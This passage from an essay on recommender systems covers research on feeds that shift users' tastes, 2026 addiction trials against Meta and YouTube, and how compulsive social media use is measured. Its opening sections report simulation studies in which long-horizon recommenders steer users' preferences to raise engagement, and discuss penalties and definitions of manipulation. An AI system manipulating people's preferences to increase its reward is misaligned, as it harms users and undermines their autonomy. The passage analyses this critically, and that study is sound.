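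The test estimates how much a person would have valued the items they chose under the new recommender if they had kept their initial preferences, or if their preferences had drifted without the recommender. Initial preferences are a crude reference point because any change from them counts as suspect. The drift without the recommender is called the natural shift, and a feed of random items is used to approximate it.

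Each of their simulated users has a taste represented by a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to be offered, an assumption based on a theory from economics. The researchers also made users more predictable near two other points, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
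|---|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their naturally drifted tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by steering users into one part of the circle. What they chose there had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding the quantities in the two lower rows to the reward kept the long-run system's users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

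The penalty reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this slight, but Kuaishou's engineers considered a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant, so a company is unlikely to accept such a loss unless someone forces it to.

The forecasting is the more practical part of the work. A company can't observe tastes, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and to predict how a new recommender would change them. They then trained a penalised system using only those predictions. It scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised system. Platforms hold logs of this kind, but to use them this way they would have to assume how tastes lead to choices. Real people's tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out.

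### Who approves of the change

Natural drift is a doubtful standard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" should mean random items, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no platform at all. People might also become more extreme without a recommender. Russell told the World Economic Forum that just reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences. Most people think university changes students for the better and cults change their members for the worse, but nobody has a general rule for telling good changes from bad ones.

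Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, much like the second-order desires discussed earlier. One of the researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A cookery feed that changed this taste would be helpful, yet the safe-shift test would flag it. People also have preferences about how they change, and may welcome learning but resent being manipulated. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service could warn people before showing them something likely to change them, as film classifications warn of violence.

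They acknowledge that a recommender that needs its users' approval could change what those users approve of. Meta-preferences are probably more stable than everyday tastes, but no one knows how easily a feed could shift them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which version of a person a system should serve, and found fault with all of them. Serving the initial self can trap people. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served his initial self would keep him at it. If the system serves the final self instead, it has an incentive to make that self easy to please. The most cautious rule permits an action only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, the original Bob and the converted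 Bob disagree so completely that this rule permits only doing nothing.

### Influence and manipulation

A feed that gets someone interested in jazz has influenced them, but few people would call that manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort the many definitions of manipulation by four features: an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness and harm.

Under this definition, even a system without a mind intends an effect if its behaviour reflects some process of planning how that effect serves its objective. One possible sign of intent is that the behaviour changes when the effect no longer serves the objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender showed this sign when it gave opposing articles to partisans but not to centrists. A feed that polarised people by showing them random articles would have influenced them without intending to.

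Whether manipulation must be covert is more disputed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably must be, because someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. Gell's thought-traps raise the same difficulty for requiring covertness, because they hold visitors who walk in knowingly.

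Harm is the hardest to settle. Software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless without that incentive. A definition that treated all intentional influence as manipulation would therefore wrongly include teaching software.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

The strategy in the ten-day example is worthwhile only for a system that counts rewards at least six days ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning component that YouTube deployed, which counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Its reported effects on watch time were below 1%. Its horizon is too short for a plan that takes three days to begin producing gains. It is long enough for faster changes, since someone can watch hundreds of short videos in four hours, but a change that quick may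 be a passing mood rather than a new taste.

Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post saw this as a reason for more concern, but noted that Facebook's paper didn't show whether planning ahead had worked better than a simpler method that considers only the next response.

Kuaishou has gone further, tuning a feed to users' long-run relationships with creators. Retention rose only slightly, which suggests that the system did little to change the average user, although the average could hide large changes in a few people. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues wrote only that many platforms, including YouTube and Meta, "seem to be considering" a switch to long-term measures with more powerful reinforcement learning. Public accounts of these systems report watch time and retention, which don't measure whether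 users' tastes have changed.

### Assumed users

The main weakness of the case is that its demonstrations use simulated people, whom the researchers designed to be changeable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive. The studies also make conflicting assumptions about how users change. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, seeing an article makes readers want more of the same, while in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes partisans want more of their own side's. A policy that worked on one population could therefore fail on the other.

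The simulations show that if people's tastes respond to a feed in some exploitable way, ordinary training methods can find it without anyone intending them to. Later evidence on real users has to establish how tastes actually respond.

Recent theoretical results depend heavily on how users are assumed to behave. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats tastes as fixed, although its users' tastes move towards whatever it shows them. The more it relied on its existing estimates of their tastes instead of trying other items, the more it could polarise them. This happened without any long-run incentive, so a feed that narrows people's tastes isn't by itself evidence of tampering. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their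 tastes. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on their opinions.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with real users. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour and changed the mix of content categories in their feeds. The platform became more engaging, even after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. However, the campaign started the change, so the experiment doesn't show that a recommender would start one to increase its own reward.

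## The sceptics' view: choice, habit and moral panic

The anthropologists, psychologists, economists and safety researchers all treat long hours on a feed as a possible sign of trouble. Sceptics think people spend most of those hours there simply because they like what they are watching. The companies argued this in several American trials in 2026, against plaintiffs who said social media had addicted children. Some psychologists, media scholars and free-speech advocates, including some who strongly dislike the companies, have made related arguments.

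### People come back because they like it

In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a suit brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. According to Huamani and Ortutay's *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (2026), he relied on the "basic assumption" that people use a thing more when it is valuable to them. This is the revealed-preference assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues questioned with their example of a bowl of potato chips. YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, described the recommender similarly, telling the jury, "It's just asking you what you like to watch," according to Oman Observer's *YouTube argues it isn’t social media in trial* (2026).

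Sceptics also argue that a feed that bored or upset people might hold them for an evening but would eventually lose them to a rival. At the opening of a trial in Oakland in August 2026, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt said that the company's leaders don't expect to do well if people dislike the service (The Straits Times, *Meta rejects allegations it sought to hook children as landmark trial begins*, 2026). Zuckerberg likewise said he wanted long-term appeal rather than short-term hooks, KVIA reports. When the US government accused Meta of running an illegal monopoly, the company's lawyer replied that it had plenty of competition and that consumers had been "the big winners", according to Fortune (2025).

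This argument fits some of the earlier evidence. Many participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were content with their phone use, and clickbait can make users lose trust in a service.

Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he didn't think it applied. The defence is weak because people use both valuable and addictive things a lot, so hours of use can't show which kind a feed is.

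Competition helps only if people compare what a whole visit to each app would be like before they choose one. Someone who foresaw that one app's moreish videos would keep them too long would pick another, and competition would work as the sceptics say. But the moreish app would get longer visits from the people who opened it, so it would do better in a test of engagement. People often open an app because of a notification or boredom, without comparing it with anything else. If every company keeps the changes that raise time spent or retention, someone who leaves one feed will find another of the same kind.

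Meta has come close to conceding this. After agreeing in August 2026 to limit teenagers' use, it urged TikTok and YouTube to do the same, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta (2026)). If Meta expected users to favour a less absorbing app, it would not need its rivals to join in, though teenagers may switch just because they dislike limits that adults impose on them.

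Whether the companies' targets have changed is also less clear than their defence suggests. Lanier showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit increases in time spent, AAP reports. In a deposition for a separate New Mexico case, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been a major goal but said the company had focused on other measures since about 2017, according to Lee's *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (2026). If those measures include retention, Seaver's objection applies, since people who stay are not always satisfied. The sceptics are still right that heavy use alone proves nothing. Critics need evidence that people would have chosen otherwise, such as the limits participants in *Digital Addiction* set and kept.

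### Users who train their feeds

Researchers in cultural studies have found that many users are active participants who develop "folk theories", or informal explanations of how an algorithm works, and act on them.

For *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016), the media scholar Taina Bucher searched Twitter over nine months for remarks about Facebook's algorithm and interviewed 25 of the people who had made them. Kayla, a student who had used dating apps, cancelled a gym membership and looked for a baby shower gift, joked that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Lena, a Democrat in New York, decided that the algorithm had misjudged her because she kept getting conservative news, celebrity gossip and a suggestion to "poke" her ex-boyfriend.

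Bucher uses "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people imagine and experience algorithms, and for what those ideas lead them to do. These ideas can shape the algorithm, because people act on them and the system learns from their actions. But everyone in Bucher's study had already tweeted about the algorithm. Bucher cites an earlier study in which 62.5% of 40 Facebook users did not know that the company selected what appeared in their feeds.

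TikTok users seem more aware of the algorithm. *The most aggressive of algorithms* (Siles and Meléndez-Moran, 2021) describes seven focus groups held in mid-2020 with 35 young Costa Ricans. The researchers avoided the word "algorithm", but in every group participants brought it up within ten minutes. They spoke of "training" their feeds. Daniela, who hated dance videos, swiped past them fast so that the algorithm would register her dislike. Valentina was careful with likes because a misplaced one could disrupt her feed. Once the training had worked, people sat back and enjoyed the results. Catalina said, "I shaped it and now I love what I have."

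A later study, *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms*, based on 20 interviews in Brazil, also describes users' strategies for training TikTok. For *Learning to like TikTok . . . and not*, also later, Siles González, Valerio Alfaro and Meléndez Moran asked 43 first-time users to keep diaries for a month. The users found the recommendations more relevant at some times than at others, and some came to reject the app in various ways. Their reactions are evidence against the view that the feed is irresistible.

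Yet knowing how a feed works does not by itself give people control over it. Many participants in the Costa Rican focus groups called themselves addicted and thought this was because the personalisation worked too well. By training the app, they had helped make it hard to leave, since every like and quick swipe improved the data about what would hold their attention. Daniela could get rid of the dances, but another video would still start. A participant called Mónica complained that the algorithm "boxes you" in by showing only what you already like.

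These users, though, mostly used "addiction" to mean losing track of time and finding it hard to interrupt something pleasant. Many didn't open TikTok every day, or did so only when they had time to spare. They were all students or recent graduates, and the pandemic was keeping them at home. The study is good evidence that skilled and mostly contented users exist, but it can't show how common they are.

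### Earlier alarms

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this study because hardly anyone now worries about radio drama.

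Smartphones, online games and social media are the latest in a series of media to cause alarm. In the 18th century, critics feared that novels caused reading addiction and immoral behaviour. As the number of American radio sets grew from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940, one expert on children warned that "no locks will keep this intruder out". An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

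Orben explains the repetition as a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology, often because they believe that technology changes society and that society can do little about it. Politicians then take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory from the last technology to build on. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

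*Living Online Is a Societal Phase, Not a Dangerous Addiction* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, says that people tend to become less dependent on technology in their twenties and thirties. It compares the urge to be online to the enthusiasm of earlier generations of teenagers for radio, films and music.

This history is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it can't show that the present alarm is false. A list of panics includes the warnings that now look silly and leaves out those that proved right, such as early warnings about cigarettes. Orben complains that research is slow and wasteful, which could be true even if some technologies do harm. If each cycle ends before scientists have an answer, people's amusement at radio addiction shows only that they stopped worrying about it.

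Feeds also differ from older media because a recommender chooses for each person and learns from the response, while a radio station in 1940 sent every house the same programme, and the programme ended. Sceptics can fairly reply that people thought radio was uniquely invasive too. Preston's study is still a useful warning about measurement, because a definition under which more than half of all children are severely addicted is probably too loose.

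### Habit, addiction and harm

Many sceptics accept that some people use feeds more than is good for them but object to calling this addiction. A habit is behaviour set off automatically by a cue, such as reaching for a phone at a bus stop, and it need not be harmful or hard to stop. Calling such a habit an addiction treats it as a medical condition. People who believe they have a disease may feel less able to change what they do, and researchers have tested this.

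The companies make the first part of this argument. Zuckerberg said that people use "addictive" colloquially, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the idea that anyone can be clinically addicted to social media. According to Fortune (2026), Schmidt told the Los Angeles jury that some researchers doubt social media addiction exists or prefer another term for heavy use. Li cited records to argue that Kaley had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years. He added that neither her father nor her therapist had considered her an addict, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026).

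A five-year average can hide months of very heavy use, and this one leaves out Instagram. The companies have also made important concessions. Schmidt said there was "no dispute" that some people struggle with social media. A Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, though she saw evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). Replacing "addiction" with "problematic use" leaves open how many people have lost control of their use and how badly. ITIF's point about age doesn't settle this either, because a teenager can lose two years of sleep and schoolwork even if the urge fades at 25. The sceptics' objection is strongest against people who call everyone who scrolls a lot addicted.

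The companies also deny that their products cause mental illness. Zuckerberg testified that research has not proved it, Court TV reports. Lawyers for both companies said that Kaley had turned to the apps to cope with problems that began elsewhere, and Meta pointed to her turbulent home life. The jury still found against them, but the test required only that social media be a "substantial factor" in her harm, as PBS explains. Someone who uses an app to cope can also use it compulsively. Eyal's method for building habit-forming products relies on loneliness to bring people back, and a teenager escaping an unhappy home may find it especially hard to put the phone down. The companies' defence is therefore stronger against the claim that a feed made someone ill than against the claim that it made them struggle to stop using it.

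In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle the states' claims for up to $18 billion. The journalist Mathew Ingram argues in *That $18-billion Facebook case is based mostly on vibes* (2026) that the settlement proves nothing, because Meta admitted nothing and paid to get the cases out of the public eye. He sees no conclusive proof of addiction or harm, and rejects any comparison with tobacco. He is right that a settlement is not a finding of fact, but his estimate that the sum is less than a tenth of one per cent of Meta's revenue is far too low. According to the Straits Times, $200 billion is about three years of Meta's after-tax profit, so $18 billion would be about three months' worth.

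### Ranking as speech

Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, calls Meta "a terrible company" but thinks the verdicts against it endanger free expression. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, people generally can't sue a website over what its users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided this restriction by suing over design features such as autoplay, as The Next Web's *YouTube appeals the social media addiction verdict, arguing it isn’t social media* explains.

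In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026), Masnick argues that nobody can separate design from content. He imagines an Instagram that keeps its infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but shows only videos of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, so in his view the features matter only because of the posts they deliver. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who regards choices about how to present users' posts as a publisher's editorial decisions. Even a small forum that puts the newest post first has made such a choice. Masnick fears that if courts treat these choices as product defects, Section 230 will protect almost nothing, and only the largest companies will be able to afford to host other people's speech.

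In a filing described in MLex's *Google pushes for new trial, judgment in Calif. social media addiction case* (2026), Google argued that the First Amendment protects more than the videos themselves, and objected to the plaintiff's attack on likes, notifications and curated feeds.

The paint example shows that design needs content to have an effect, but design may still affect how long people watch content they like. Nobody would play a slot machine that never paid out, yet the speed of the machine still affects how long people play. A fair test would keep the videos the same and change only the design. If people watch for longer than they intended only when autoplay is on, autoplay is the cause.

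The objection is also stronger for some features than others. A rule against autoplay or midnight notifications can apply to every video regardless of its message, but a rule about ranking affects whose posts people see. A company afraid of being sued might bury lawful posts on upsetting subjects. The trial judge ruled in June 2026 that Section 230 did not bar Kaley's claims, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), and both companies have appealed.

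The free-speech defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that a recommender only reflects what people like to watch. An editor who tries to print what readers want still decides what to print. If a feed expresses a company's editorial judgement, the company shares responsibility with its users for what they watch.

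## How common compulsive use is, and how it is measured

Published estimates of the share of people who are addicted to social media, or at risk of addiction, range from about 2% to nearly 30%. The studies differ in whom they survey and how they define the problem, and a small change in the definition can halve the figure.

### From heavy use to addiction

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón distinguishes a habit from a need. Someone who scrolls through Instagram in bed every night has a habit, cued by going to bed, and Rincón sees no problem as long as they can miss a night without minding. If missing a night leaves them restless or irritable, the habit has become a need, and Rincón would start to worry.

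*When time slows down* points out that of two people who spend the same amount of time on social media, only one may have a problem. A person who messages relatives abroad for three hours a day is a heavy user but may have no wish to stop. Use becomes compulsive when people struggle to control it and continue even though they want to stop or it is harming them.

Addiction is a stronger claim than compulsive use. Clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms that includes loss of control, craving, continued use despite harm, and withdrawal (feeling bad when the substance or activity is unavailable). Many also look for tolerance, the need for more to get the same effect.

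Researchers often prefer the looser term "problematic use". Demetrovics, Czakó and colleagues recommend it in *Are you on the internet or using screen-based devices?* because it includes people whose use harms them but who don't have a clinical disorder. They would keep "disorder" for diagnosed cases. But readers easily mistake estimates of problematic use for estimates of addiction.

### What a doctor can diagnose

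Psychiatrists rely mainly on two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. The current eleventh revision of the ICD recognises gaming disorder. A patient has it if they have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite the harm, and if this pattern is serious enough to disrupt their life. The DSM lists "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition that needs more study.

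Social media addiction is in neither diagnostic manual, as *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* notes. Rincón says that clinicians therefore rely on questionnaires, although they see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients usually seek help for anxiety, depression or a drug problem rather than for an addiction to Instagram, and the trouble with their phone emerges later.

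A condition can exist before a diagnostic manual lists it, so the absence of social media addiction from the manuals doesn't prove that nobody is addicted. Demetrovics and colleagues see growing support for recognising a social media use disorder, but acknowledge that there is still little of the evidence needed to validate the diagnosis.

In November 2026 an international commission set up by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry* urged governments to treat problematic internet use as a global public health problem and called for regulation of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. These recommendations don't change either manual. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), the commission estimates that the problem may affect more than 10% of the world's population, but warns that studies define it so differently that their results are hard to compare.

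José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, criticised the commission's report in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet* (2026). He thinks the commission left out prominent sceptics and reviewed the evidence selectively. He also objects to the category of "problematic internet use", which he compares to "problematic use of the urban environment". People gamble and shop on the internet, but in his view a gambling disorder is an illness because of the gambling, wherever it takes place.

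Demetrovics and colleagues, three of whom also contributed to the commission, defend umbrella terms by pointing out that "anxiety disorder" also covers several conditions. They cite research suggesting that problematic gaming and problematic social media use share some causes and effective treatments. An umbrella term may well help a doctor screen patients, but for judging feeds, Perales's objection is strong, because the 10% includes compulsive shoppers and people who can't stop looking up their symptoms.

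### Six questions

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale is one of the most widely used questionnaires. It has one question for each of six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths considers common to all addictions. People rate how often they had each experience in the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

| Component | How often in the past year have you… |
|---|---|
| Salience | thought a lot about social media, or planned to use it? |
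| Tolerance | felt an urge to use it more and more? |
| Mood modification | used it to forget personal problems? |
| Withdrawal | become restless or troubled when you couldn't use it? |
| Conflict | used it so much that your work or studies suffered? |
| Relapse | tried to cut down and failed? |

Total scores range from 6 to 30. People answer consistently, and *Social media addiction* cites a study in which young adults' scores changed little over three months. But consistent answers don't show how high a score must be to indicate a problem. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses a total of 18 to mark elevated risk, but says that no cut-off has been universally validated.

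A survey of 5,961 Hungarian adolescents, described in *Psychometric Properties of Three Simplified Chinese Online-Related Addictive Behavior Instruments*, proposed a score of 19 as the threshold for problematic use. *Social media addiction* uses the same threshold but calls everyone who reaches it addicted. *Relationships between Severity of Internet Gaming Disorder, Severity of Problematic Social Media* requires a score over 19. *From Emotional (Dys)Regulation to Internet Addiction* gives 24 as the best threshold for a possible clinical diagnosis.

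Suppose scores in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of people would score at least 18, 12% at least 19, 8% at least 20 and 1.4% at least 24. A newspaper could use the same answers to report that one person in six is at risk or that one in seventy may be ill, depending on the cutoff.

Other researchers count symptoms instead of adding up points. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* applies a liberal rule, which requires a score of 3 or more on at least four questions, and a conservative rule, which requires that score on all six. The answers of four invented people, listed in the order of the questions above, show how the rules differ.

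| | Answers | Total | Liberal rule | Conservative rule | 19 or more | 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 14 | yes | no | no | no |
| Ben | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1 | 19 | no | no | yes | no |
| Dev | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 24 | yes | no | yes | yes |

The conservative rule and the cut-off of 24 are both meant to find severe cases, but here they pick out different people. Ben meets the conservative rule by giving the middle answer to every question, while Dev, who has four symptoms very often, does not meet it.

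The scale also gives every symptom equal weight, although the questions about harm to work and failed attempts to cut down come closest to measuring compulsion. Chloe reaches 19 because she thinks about social media constantly, wants more of it and uses it to forget her problems. Yet her work hasn't suffered and she has hardly ever tried to cut down and failed, so there is little sign that her use is compulsive.

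Estimates of social media addiction among students are high. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies, with 35,520 participants, that estimated 18.4% of university students were addicted, and a survey of 1,110 students in Singapore that found 29.5% at risk. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* gives a figure of about 24% for social media users in general. Pooling many studies reduces random error, but if most of them set the threshold for addiction too low, the pooled estimate will still be too high.

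### Teenagers in 44 countries and regions

The largest survey of adolescents is the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study. In 2022 it covered almost 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in Europe, central Asia and Canada, according to WHO Europe's *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024). It classed 11% of them as problematic users of social media, up from 7% in 2018. The Star's *WHO sees rise in 'problematic' social media use for European teens* (2024) reports rates of 13% among girls and 9% among boys.

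Pupils counted as problematic users if they reported at least six symptoms, such as failing to control their use or neglecting other activities. This is a fairly demanding standard, but it relies on pupils' own reports rather than a clinical interview.

The study, known as HBSC, also separates problematic use from heavy use. It classed another 32% of adolescents as "intense" users, who are in touch with people online almost all the time but report too few symptoms to count as problematic. Intense users outnumbered problematic ones by almost three to one, so treating constant use as a sign of addiction would misclassify most of these teenagers.

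The increase since 2018 is large, but the pandemic and the rapid spread of TikTok both came between the two surveys, and the survey can't separate their effects. Differences between countries are larger still. The Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 11-year-olds who report problematic social media use* gives rates of 17–18% in Romania and 4–5% in the Netherlands. Children in both countries can use much the same apps, so family rules, conditions at school or the way children understand the questions probably explain part of the gap.

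### People who call themselves addicted

The lowest estimate comes from the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

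Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. The sample is also much older than the users people worry about most. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study should be repeated with people aged 12 to 30. But the gap between 18% and 2% is too wide to be sampling error. Many people who say they are addicted to Instagram seem to mean that it is pleasant and hard to interrupt, as the Costa Rican students did about TikTok.

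Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage people to describe social media use as an addiction. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". The count doesn't show how many of the articles endorsed the idea of addiction, and some may have disputed it.

In an experiment with another 824 Instagram users, the researchers asked one group to reflect on their use as an addiction before answering questions about it. This group felt less in control than people who had not done the exercise, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The experiment therefore supports the sceptics' warning that the addiction label can discourage people, but it doesn't show that this group went on to use Instagram for longer.

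There can also be a great deal of unwanted use even if few people are addicted. People didn't need to be addicted to find the time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment useful.

### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Xiao, Meng and Brown (2025) used data on 4,285 American children from a long-running project that questions the same children repeatedly. They tracked symptoms of addictive use over four years, rather than hours of use, and grouped the children by how their scores changed. In some groups, for example, scores stayed low throughout, while in others they rose.

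Addictive use of social media increased over the four years in 31.3% of the children, and addictive use of mobile phones in 24.6%. WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows* describes the 31.3% as about a third of children becoming "increasingly addicted". That figure counts children whose scores rose, whether or not they passed a diagnostic threshold, so it isn't the share who are addicted. Children whose addictive use was high or increasing had a higher risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than those whose use stayed low.

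The study is a good reason to ask whether people can control their use, as well as how many hours they spend. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician who studies adolescents' screen use, told WBHM that signs of addiction predict poor mental health and suicide risk better than screen time does. Doctors can treat these signs as a warning without knowing what causes them.

Anyone who wants to change the feed does need to know the cause, but an observational study can't establish it. Nobody assigned the children at random to addictive or moderate use. Bullying may make a child suicidal and also lead the child to use the phone compulsively to escape. Researchers can adjust for such differences between children only if they have measured them. Depression may also come first and make it harder to stop scrolling. The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission considers it plausible that the influence runs both ways, according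 to Healthcare in Europe.

Part of the link between compulsive use scores and children's problems can also come from the wording of the questions. The Bergen scale counts using social media to forget one's problems as a symptom, so children with more problems will tend to score higher even if social media does them no harm.

### Six weeks without an account

Randomised experiments avoid these difficulties because researchers choose at random who leaves the platform. In the largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users before the American election of November 2020. They asked some to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week.

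People who left Facebook for the whole period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who came back after a week. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, either effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram from women under 25. These breakdowns were exploratory, so further research would need to confirm them.

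The experiments are strong evidence that leaving one of these services for a few weeks makes people slightly happier on average. They are weaker evidence of how people would feel if the services had never existed. Each participant left while most of their friends stayed, and in a collective trap, people who leave alone miss out. Participants could also spend the time on other apps. And the weeks before a bitter election may have been an unusually good time to be away.

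A small average effect on mood also can't show how many people use a service compulsively. Someone may be unable to stop yet feel no worse for it, and a large benefit for a few people would hardly change an average over thousands.

Withdrawal is a more direct test of addiction, but this design can't detect it well because any restlessness should be strongest in the first few days, when both groups were off the platform. The one-week restriction study described earlier measured craving directly and found no increase. That counts against the idea that most users are dependent in the way smokers are. It doesn't rule out withdrawal in the small minority with severe symptoms, whom a study of ordinary users would mostly miss.

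The Bergen scale can't fill this gap, because its withdrawal question relies on people's memories of how they felt when they couldn't use social media, and people who have rarely gone without it have few such memories.

### Remembered time and logged time

Much of the older research linked wellbeing to the hours people said they spent online. But such estimates can be very inaccurate, as Jiang, Yan and Yang found when they asked students about their weekly viewing.

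Demetrovics and colleagues explain why people now find it harder to estimate how much time they spend online. In the 1990s people dialled in and disconnected when they had finished, so a session had a clear beginning and end. Now they check a phone dozens of times a day, often while watching television or talking to someone, and have to add up many short visits that they barely noticed. They also have to decide whether a film streamed to a television or a message sent during a video counts as time on the internet.

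Logs don't rely on memory, but they have other flaws. A phone's log misses whatever its owner watches on a laptop or tablet. It also leaves out context, so an hour spent gaming with family looks the same as an hour spent gaming alone to avoid them. An app left open while the phone sits on a table may count as in use. Self-reports and logs therefore disagree partly because they count different things, and neither is simply the correct version of the other.

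Demetrovics and colleagues conclude that logs can't fully replace asking people about their use. Only the person can say whether they meant to stop an hour ago. The best evidence of compulsive use would come from asking people in advance how long they want to spend, then logging how long they actually spend.

### The feed and everything else

Very little of this evidence is about recommenders. The questions on the Bergen scale are about "social media", which includes private messages, group chats and posts from friends as well as the ranked feed. A teenager who becomes restless without Instagram would give the same answer whether they missed the videos or were worried about what classmates were saying in a chat.

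HBSC defines intense users as people in nearly constant contact with others, which describes their conversations more than their feeds. The *JAMA* study tracked addictive use of phones and video games alongside social media. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* points out that measures of screen time, which are broader still, can combine gaming, chatting, video and reading. People who deactivated Facebook lost their groups, event invitations and messages from old friends as well as its feed.

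The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission lists personalised recommendations, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications among the features that can encourage excessive use. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the surveys can't be used to work out how much each one contributes. To do that, researchers would at least have to ask the Bergen questions about the feed and about messages separately, and log the time people spend on each. Outsiders usually can't get those times from a phone's record, which gives one total for the whole app. The companies can measure them, because they know which part of the app each person is using and which videos the recommender chose.

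## TikTok: internal documents, viewing records and the EU's findings

The feed is easier to separate from everything else on TikTok, because people there mostly watch what the recommender picks. The app shows one video at a time, so the system gets a clear response to each. On a page of twenty posts, it would have to infer which one had the person's attention.

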